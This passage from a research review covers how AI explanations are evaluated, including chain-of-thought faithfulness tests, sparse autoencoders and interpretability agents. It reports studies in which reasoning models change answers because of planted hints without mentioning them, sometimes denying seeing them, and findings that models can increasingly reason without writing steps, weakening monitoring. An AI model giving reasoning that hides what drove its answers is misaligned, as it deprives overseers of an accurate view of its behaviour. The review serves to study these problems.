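Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think the experiments gave explanations little chance to help. Participants typically did about 30 cases in one session and never found out which of their answers were right, so they couldn't learn when an explanation signalled a problem. Only 10 of the 74 studies told any participants the right answer after each case. Berger and colleagues split the results by whether studies gave this feedback.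 On their scale, zero means that people with AI did as well as the better of the two alone, and one unit is one standard deviation of performance.

| Participants got | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, but not the right answers | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and the right answers | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without explanations, being told the right answers made no clear difference. This fits the idea that people need feedback to find out how to use an explanation. But the second row is based on only 24 results, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave feedback may have been easier in other ways.

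The newest analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

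That doesn't contradict the older finding, because the comparison is with people working alone. If explanations make people more willing to copy an AI that is better than they are, their results will improve even if they understand nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar advantage for explanations when the comparison is with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. They treat the finding as exploratory because they tested many study characteristics one at a time without correcting for the number of comparisons. Experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways.

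### How much could an explanation help?

When explanations don't improve decisions, the explanations may be bad, or there may have been nothing to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose working out the possible gain before testing anyone. They describe the task by the actions a available, the unknown fact s that determines which action is right, and the payoff u(a, s). If x is everything on the table about one case, then

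R₀ = max over a of E[u(a, s)],

R = E over x of (max over a of E[u(a, s) | x]),

Δ = R − R₀.

R₀ is the payoff from taking the same action in every case, using whichever single action does best overall. R is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows how x relates to s and makes the best use of it. Δ is the most anyone could gain over R₀ by telling cases apart.

Suppose a loan officer gets one point for lending to someone who will repay or refusing someone who won't. Half of the applicants have high incomes, and the officer knows nothing else about them.

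| High-income applicants who repay | Low-income applicants who repay | R₀ | R | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the second row, income predicts repayment, but the best decision is still to lend to everyone. No explanation can improve the decisions of an officer who already does that.

These formulas don't include the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who has x and the model's output gains nothing from an explanation, because it is computed from those two things and so can't add information about s. Explanations can only help people who miss something in x or the output. The next step is to collect the decisions people make without explanations, and to calculate how much an ideal decision-maker who saw only those decisions would gain by also seeing the explanation. If the gain is close to zero, the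 explanation mostly repeats what people had already noticed, though it could still help by drawing their attention to something in x.

They applied this to two published experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of Δ, and highlighted words or similar reviews contained roughly 26% to 39% of what those decisions missed. Showing people highlighted words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. In the second, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. With one exception, the explanations added almost nothing to what people's own decisions contained, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 points to +1.

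The calculation matches the results, but only for two experiments whose outcomes were already known. Guo and colleagues say it would have predicted the failure in the second experiment. Using it to predict the outcomes of new experiments would test that claim.

The bound is also harder to compute for real tasks than for the loan officer's. Every review is different, so an "ideal" decision-maker could memorise the right answer to each one. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on new data, which makes the bound depend on the grouping. People may also know things that aren't in x, such as what a doctor learns from seeing the patient. In that case, Guo and colleagues add the person's own decisions to x and check whether the bound rises.

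### Engineers have other tools

An engineer who wants to detect something in a language model, or change the model's behavior, can usually use tools that require fewer resources than a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A fair test of usefulness compares the SAE with those tools, much as a fair user study includes an empty explanation as a control.

SAEs did badly in two such comparisons in 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that probes built on SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and said it would give SAE research a lower priority. Wu and colleagues found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. To try to make a model write about cake, for example, researchers can steer it by adding a multiple of a "cake" feature's direction to its internal activity, but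 writing the request into the prompt worked better than this kind of steering.

Defenders of SAEs argue that a probe can find only what an engineer already has labelled examples of, while an SAE might reveal something nobody thought to look for. The audits of models with hidden behaviours offer some support, because an SAE made one such behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, much easier to detect. But two tools that used only prompts helped even more, and they also didn't require the auditor to know what to look for.

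Guo and colleagues ran a smaller audit. They trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them, then had another language model judge which was which from the models' most important SAE features. Seeing one or two features didn't help the judge, but seeing five raised its accuracy by four percentage points. By their calculation, three features already contained almost all the information an ideal judge would need, so this judge missed most of it. An experienced engineer might get more out of the same features. The audit also compared the features with no explanation rather than with a simpler tool.

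Perhaps SAEs would be more useful if their features were easier to interpret. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models to find out. They measured interpretability with the description-based score on which partly random SAEs had done nearly as well as trained ones. For steering, they used the AxBench score. A judge gives 0 to 2 points each for expressing the concept (C), following the user's instruction (I) and fluency (F), and

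steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

This average gives the most weight to low scores. A text that scores 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2, and a text that never mentions the concept gets 0, however fluent it is.

More interpretable SAEs were better for steering, but only slightly. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest for SAEs with about 50 features active at once (0.54) and seemed to disappear for those with several hundred.

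Picking the right features mattered much more. Wang and colleagues selected features for steering by measuring how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next word. Average scores on the three models rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, still low on a scale that goes up to 2.

They also report that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishes after this selection, with a correlation of −0.07. But that figure compares interpretability with the percentage by which selection improved an SAE's score, not with the final score. An SAE that steered badly at first has more room for a large percentage gain. The result therefore shows only that interpretability doesn't predict which SAEs benefit from selection.

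### Useful but false, true but useless

Guo and colleagues argue that people want explanations for a purpose, so evaluators should judge explanations by how well they serve it. Evaluators can then score people's decisions against the facts without knowing how the model works, which nobody knows for a large model. They can also find failures that a faithfulness test would miss, such as a correct heatmap that many people could do nothing with.

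A false explanation can be useful. In the experiment with hotel reviews, one group saw highlights on random words. Its accuracy still rose by 7 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 10), compared with 10 points for the real highlights. Random words can't explain a model, so something else must have helped, perhaps that people read more carefully when parts of a text are marked. The same effect may account for most of the apparent benefit of the real highlights, which would have been credited to the explanation method if there had been no random group. An evaluator who wants to credit the content of a heatmap therefore needs a random heatmap as a control, just as one who tests sentences needs an empty sentence.

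A true explanation can also be useless for a particular task. When 70% of low-income applicants repay, an officer who already lends to everyone can't make better decisions even with the loan model's complete formula. But a regulator who read the same formula would learn that the model approves people because of their postcodes.

The two criteria agree more closely when the task is to find out something about the model. The framework of Guo and colleagues allows such tasks, because the unknown fact s can be about the model, such as whether it uses postcodes. In their audit, s was the training data. "Approved because of high income" would do badly in the postcode case, since it would lead the regulator to the wrong answer. When s is a fact about the world, such as whether a review is deceptive, good decisions are weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. That may not matter to a shop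 that only wants fewer fake reviews, but it should matter to someone who has to defend the model's reasons in court, and to anyone who expects conditions to change, because a false explanation may then stop helping without warning.

Baer and colleagues suggest an experiment that would separate an explanation's usefulness from its truth. Their simulated AI was always right, so an explanation that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. A new study could vary these two kinds of correctness independently. Some participants would see a model that decides for a bad reason, with an explanation that states that reason. Others would see the same model with an explanation that gives a good reason the model never used. If the second group trusted the model more and made worse decisions when it was wrong, the study would have measured the harm done by a plausible but false explanation.

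## Explanations written or graded by language models

A language model can give a good reason that had nothing to do with its answer, even if no experimenter planted that reason. Gilpin and colleagues saw this risk in systems that generate their own explanations, which may give a reasonable account of an unreasonable process. Fluent writing makes the mismatch harder to notice. People now also use language models to describe the internal parts of other models and to grade explanations, so fluency can mislead evaluators as well as users.

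### Adding a hint

One way to test a self-explanation is to give the model a reason that it ought not to use and see whether it owns up. The evaluator adds something irrelevant to the question, such as a note that reads "I think the answer is B":

1. Ask each question without the hint and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer.
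4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases presents the hint as a reason.

This is a planted-flaw test. Its first three steps confirm that the model used the cue, and they don't rely on anything the model wrote. They need a correction because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the model switches its answer on 30 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those cases. If asking again without a hint would have produced 5 of the switches, the hint caused only about 25, and the model mentioned it in 10 of 25 cases, or 40%, rather than 33%.

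In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a cue in the prompt can shift a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. One cue was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). Models given these examples tended to choose (A) on new questions and wrote arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) traces this line of work to that study, and *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises the finding as rationalising answers that come from superficial cues.

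Those models wrote out steps only when someone prompted them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Some reasoning models have even denied seeing a hint while using it, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*

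These averages depend heavily on which hints the evaluator picks. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps the model mentions harmful hints more often because they conflict with its own working and so give it something to discuss. A developer who wanted to report a high acknowledgment rate could get one by testing mostly harmful hints.

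The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to standard questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. One such pair could be a simple error, but a consistent preference for "yes" would suggest that something other than the arguments determines the answer. The paper found reasoning models more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

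### Cutting or altering the reasoning

Evaluators use hint tests to look for reasons that are missing from the text. They can also test whether the stated reasons affect the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter language model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 pieces of reasoning for each question, averaging about four sentences each, and changed them in four ways.

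| Change to the reasoning | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| Cut it off after each sentence and ask for the answer | The model had already settled on its answer |
| Put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there | The same |
| Replace it with a row of dots | The extra length lets the model do useful work that it doesn't write down |
| Reword it | The choice of words carries hidden information |

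Replacing a model's written reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy over answering with no reasoning, and rewording the reasoning barely changed performance. Lanham and colleagues therefore found no sign that the extra tokens allowed hidden computation or that the wording carried hidden information.

An inserted mistake could change the answer directly. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and got 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from there and got 6%, which wasn't among the options, and then chose 4.67%.

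However, the results varied widely across the eight tasks, four of which are shown in the table. A score of 0 means that the altered reasoning always led to the original answer, and a higher score means that the answer changed more often.

| Task | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
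| Logic questions from a civil-service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Lanham and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, probably because the model could already answer most of those. Gains in accuracy don't fully explain the differences between tasks, since answers to the logic questions were the second most dependent on reasoning even though it raised accuracy by only one point. Larger models also wrote less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

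An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the written reasoning misdescribes how the model reached it. The model may have corrected the inserted mistake in a later step, which requires using the text. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prevents a written correction by deleting everything after the corrupted step. The reasoning may also have been accurate but unnecessary, just as a high income was unnecessary for our loan applicant with the favoured postcode. Lanham and colleagues accept that a model can reach an answer before writing its reasoning and still describe its reasons correctly.

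A changed answer also doesn't show that the written reasoning includes everything that led to the answer. Suppose a hint that the answer is B leads a model to write a bad argument for B, and the argument then leads it to choose B. Cutting the argument would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass the cutting test, but it would fail a hint test because it leaves out the hint. Both results would be right, because the cutting test concerns how the text affects the answer, while the hint test concerns what led the model to write the text.

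*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) slightly overstates its findings when it reports high faithfulness for two models that answer questions about sound. The models' answers changed when the experimenters cut the written reasoning, added errors to it or replaced it with meaningless text. This shows that the answers depended on the written reasoning, but not why the models wrote it. Parcalabescu and Frank, cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, object more generally that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. Sun devotes a chapter of her thesis to checking whether existing faithfulness metrics for written reasoning are reliable.

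### When an omission matters

Defenders of written reasoning reply that it can be informative without listing every influence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued this in 2025 in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (CoT is short for chain of thought). A model can follow a hint such as "I think the answer is B" without any working, so it need not write the hint down. If using a hint took several difficult steps, the model would probably have to write down at least some of them, and a reader could find them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

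This seems right about omissions. In Gilpin and colleagues' terms, an omission makes an explanation less complete but doesn't make it false. "Her income is high, and that is enough" would be a true account of our applicant's approval, although it leaves out her postcode. Claude's story about carrying the 1 has a different fault, because it describes steps that the model apparently never took. Counting unmentioned hints can't show whether an explanation leaves something out or describes steps that never happened.

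Whether an omission matters depends on the reader. Someone checking algebra may not care what prompted the model to try it, but a regulator checking whether postcodes influenced the output will care a lot. *Lie to Me* reports a related distinction between faithfulness and monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm. Reasoning that appears faithful can still be a poor basis for monitoring if it omits the factor the observer needed to see.

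METR's argument also depends on the task being too hard for the model to do without writing, and fewer tasks meet that condition every year. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results from its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable, including the need to write things down, are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

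The trend seems to come with better models in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without written steps, and that some changes in network design also improve this kind of reasoning.

Models can now do a long calculation without writing any of it down, though this doesn't show that the reasoning they do write is false. Before relying on METR's argument, an evaluator should test whether the model can do the same task without writing anything. If it fails, it probably relied on the written steps. If it succeeds, the steps may still be accurate, but the difficulty of the task is no longer evidence that they are.

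### Grading descriptions of features

Language models also explain parts of other models. An SAE can have many thousands of features, far more than people could examine, so researchers have a language model describe each one and then test the description:

1. Show the language model some texts on which the feature is active, and have it write a short description.
2. Give it the description and a set of new texts, and have it predict which of them activate the feature.
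3. Compare the predictions with the feature's real activity.

The result is the automated interpretability score. For M new texts, Wang and colleagues write it as

score = (1/M) Σₘ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ],

where yₘ is 1 if the feature is active on text m and 0 if it isn't, ŷₘ is the prediction, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction. The procedure is forward simulation with a language model in place of the human participants and one feature in place of the whole network.

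Suppose a feature is described as "mentions of cake" and is active on 10 of 20 new texts. If 17 of the 20 predictions based on that description are correct, the score is 0.85, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But if the feature were active on only 1 of the 20 texts, the description "never active" would score 0.95. A score therefore means little unless the evaluator also states how many of the texts activated the feature.

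Even on a balanced set, a high score leaves several things untested. Either description of the neuron that could mean "doctor" or "male" would score perfectly if the doctors and the men in the new texts were the same people. The calculation also treats activity as all or nothing, so a description can score well without predicting how strongly the feature is active. Finally, a feature can be perfectly predictable even if nothing later in the network uses it. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between this score and success at steering a model.

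Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random sparse autoencoders can score nearly as high as trained ones. A low score is ambiguous too, because it may come from a muddled feature, a poor description of a clear feature, or bad predictions from a good description. To separate the last two, an evaluator could have people write some of the descriptions and have a second model make the predictions.

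### An agent that repeats published research

Describing a feature from a list of examples is a fixed routine. An AI agent that chooses its own experiments can do more of a researcher's job, but its conclusions are harder to grade. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried the obvious method of having an agent repeat published work and checking whether it reaches the same conclusions. They chose six circuit analyses in which human researchers had described what each part of the circuit does and grouped parts with the same function.

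| Model | Task | Published groups | Parts in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Missing names | 6 | 18 heads |
| GPT-2 small | Acronyms | 3 | 8 heads |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than | 2 | 8 heads and 4 MLPs |
| GPT-2 medium | Coloured objects | 3 | 27 heads |
| Pythia-160M | Missing names | 7 | 14 heads |
| LLaMA-7B | Tracking which object is in which box | 4 | 64 heads |

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, was given a list of each circuit's parts and 20 prompts for the task, and had to work out what each part did. It could see where a head directed its attention, translate the activity at any layer into the words it favoured, and replace a part's activity with activity from another prompt. In each round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. A typical part took 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls. Claude then grouped the parts by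 their descriptions.

Haklay and colleagues compared this agent with a much simpler system, which ran a fixed set of experiments and gave Claude all the results to interpret in a single round. For both systems, another language model, GPT-5, graded the descriptions by matching each one to the published description it most resembled. A separate calculation compared the groups without using a language model.

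Both systems came fairly close to the published analyses but did not consistently match them. The agent did about as well as the single-pass system, so being able to design experiments did not clearly improve its scores.

The agent's experiments may have been a waste of time, or the grading may have missed what they added because it looked only at the final descriptions. The agent tested how far its hypotheses held, for example by replacing the people in a missing-name sentence with a company and a client. The single-pass system could not revise its first guess. If an agent's checks rule out a bad hypothesis that a simpler system happened never to propose, the two get the same score.

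The agent was not always wrong when it disagreed with the published answer, either. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that at each position it attends to the token (a word or piece of a word) just before. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from a large collection of text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

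42% could be far above chance, since a head can attend to many earlier positions in a long text. So the label has some basis, but the head's behavior matches it less than half the time. The original label also came from work on sentences with missing names, and a head may behave more regularly on those than on general text. An agent that wrote "sometimes attends to the previous token" might have been more accurate than the published answer and lost marks for it. Haklay and colleagues had similar doubts about the box-tracking task, where both systems found several heads that didn't consistently perform the role the published analysis assigned them.

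### Memory or analysis?

A bigger worry is that Claude's training data had included the papers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the missing-names circuit in GPT-2 small, without giving it any experimental results, it listed particular heads by layer and number and described their functions. GPT-5, the grader, also showed signs of having been trained on descriptions of that circuit.

None of this was obvious from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's vocabulary, although one from the single-pass system used the paper's term "name mover". Its answers also contained mistakes, which a reader might have taken as evidence that it was working them out. For other tasks, Claude could often guess a plausible mechanism without seeing any results. Researchers have explained only a few behaviours in this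 much detail, so there are few candidate answers.

To find out how much the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before Claude saw them. They mixed each real result with a shuffled version of itself:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

Claude received the real results at α = 0 and only shuffled ones at α = 1. If its answers had come from memory, the noise would have made little difference. Both systems got much worse once α rose above 0.7, so memory can't account for all of their success. Below that level the noise did little harm, which may be because Claude relied on memory or because it could still detect the pattern.

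A third possibility is that Claude remembered the list of jobs and used the experiments only to decide which head did which. The noise test can't rule this out, because noise would ruin that matching too. Matching heads to a known list is much easier than discovering the jobs. An unpublished circuit would test discovery better, but there would be no published answer to grade against.

### Swapping parts that supposedly do the same job

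Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads really do the same job, exchanging them should hardly affect the model. One set of a head's weights determines which positions it attends to, and another determines what it passes on from them. The test swaps each set separately and measures how far the model's predictions for the next word move. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

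d(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√J_where + √J_what),

where J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is zero when they are identical.

The next step is to see whether heads in the same group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups. For one head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

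s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head has more in common with another group than with its own. Haklay and colleagues averaged these scores over all heads in a circuit, using 40 prompts for each task.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups (average) | Single-pass groups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
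| Missing names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups always beat random ones, which is encouraging because the test had no access to the published descriptions. Both systems beat random groups on every task too, but their average scores were close to zero or negative. Results varied a lot between runs, and on the acronym task the best run of each system reached 0.30, well above the published groups. The test could therefore help a researcher choose among several runs of the same agent.

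On four of the five tasks, groupings that did better on the swap test also tended to match the published groupings more closely. The correlation was strongest for the missing-name task in GPT-2 small (0.74) and near zero for the same task in Pythia-160M (0.03), the model with the doubtful "previous-token" head.

The main weakness is that the test doesn't evaluate the descriptions. An agent could group the heads correctly, write "detects punctuation" for a group that copies names, and get the same score. Swapping can show that two heads are interchangeable in these prompts, but testing what they do still requires the kind of intervention that Wang, Variengien and colleagues used on the heads that detect a repeated name.

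The distances can also mislead. Two heads that barely affect the output will look alike because swapping them changes little, even if they have different functions. Heads in different layers might have the same function but receive signals in different forms, so swapping them breaks both. The method so far covers only attention heads. It also can't detect memorisation, since an agent that had memorised the published groups would get the same score as those groups. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say it doesn't solve all the problems they found.

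### What users made of automated quality scores

Outside interpretability research, language models mostly grade explanations written for ordinary users. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) studied how people cope with these scores, first interviewing nine AI researchers and practitioners. Those from industry said they almost always defaulted to automated judges for open-ended text because people rarely had time to grade it. But they found the scores hard to interpret. One interviewee said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it". Checking scores this way requires the human judgment that automated grading was supposed to replace, and a grader that shares its users' mistaken expectations will seem reliable to them.

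Hossain and colleagues then built a tool, also called ExCritique, that shows how each score came about. It covers a model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures and writes its explanation after choosing an answer. Three scores between 0 and 1 grade the explanation:

- Visual fidelity turns the explanation's claims about the picture into questions, and gives the share to which a second model answers "yes".
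- Contrastiveness hides the answer options in the explanation, estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each option, and divides the support for the chosen answer by the total.
- Concept attribution is the share of relevant things in the picture that the explanation mentions.

Sixteen people, mostly doctoral students in machine learning, looked for bad explanations and questionable scores, spending ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a simpler, spreadsheet-like display. They flagged 2.44 examples on average with ExCritique and 1.69 with the other display. Nobody checked whether the flagged examples were real errors, so the tool may have made people more suspicious as well as better at spotting errors. Participants felt it helped them understand the scores better, but their trust in the scores didn't change significantly.

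Several of them criticized the scores themselves, saying that the list of relevant things was vague or included irrelevant items, and that some of the questions used to check visual fidelity were uninformative. In one example, a picture showed a cow and a sheep competing for food, but the model called their relationship symbiotic. Its explanation got a perfect 1.0 for concept attribution because it mentioned both animals. The grader scored the explanation's support for "competitive" at 0.995 and for "symbiotic" at 0.915, so contrastiveness was 0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995) = 0.479, which correctly indicates a muddled explanation. Visual fidelity was 0.333, partly because a claim about how animals get along can't be checked against a photograph.

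A score can even be right by accident. When the model described a black shirt as white, contrastiveness was 0.001, which seems appropriate for a wrong explanation. The calculation had hidden the names of the colours, though, and this removed almost everything in the explanation that could favour one answer over another. A correct explanation of the same kind might have scored just as badly.

High scores did not guarantee a correct answer either. Another question asked which of two solutions had the higher concentration of green particles. The model wrongly answered that they were equal, yet its explanation scored 0.75 for visual fidelity and 1.0 for contrastiveness. A contrastiveness of 1.0 means that the explanation supports the model's answer and none of the others, so a well-written defence of a wrong answer will also score 1.0.

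All three scores compare the explanation with the picture or the answer, not with what the model did to reach the answer. One interviewee, an associate professor, described having people grade a small sample and comparing their grades with the automated ones. This is a sensible precaution for questions people can settle by looking, such as whether there is a sheep in the picture. It can't validate a grader of faithfulness, because people can't see the model's reasons either. To validate that kind of grader, the sample has to come from models whose reasons the evaluator already knows, such as ones with a planted cue, and it should include fluent explanations that leave the cue out.
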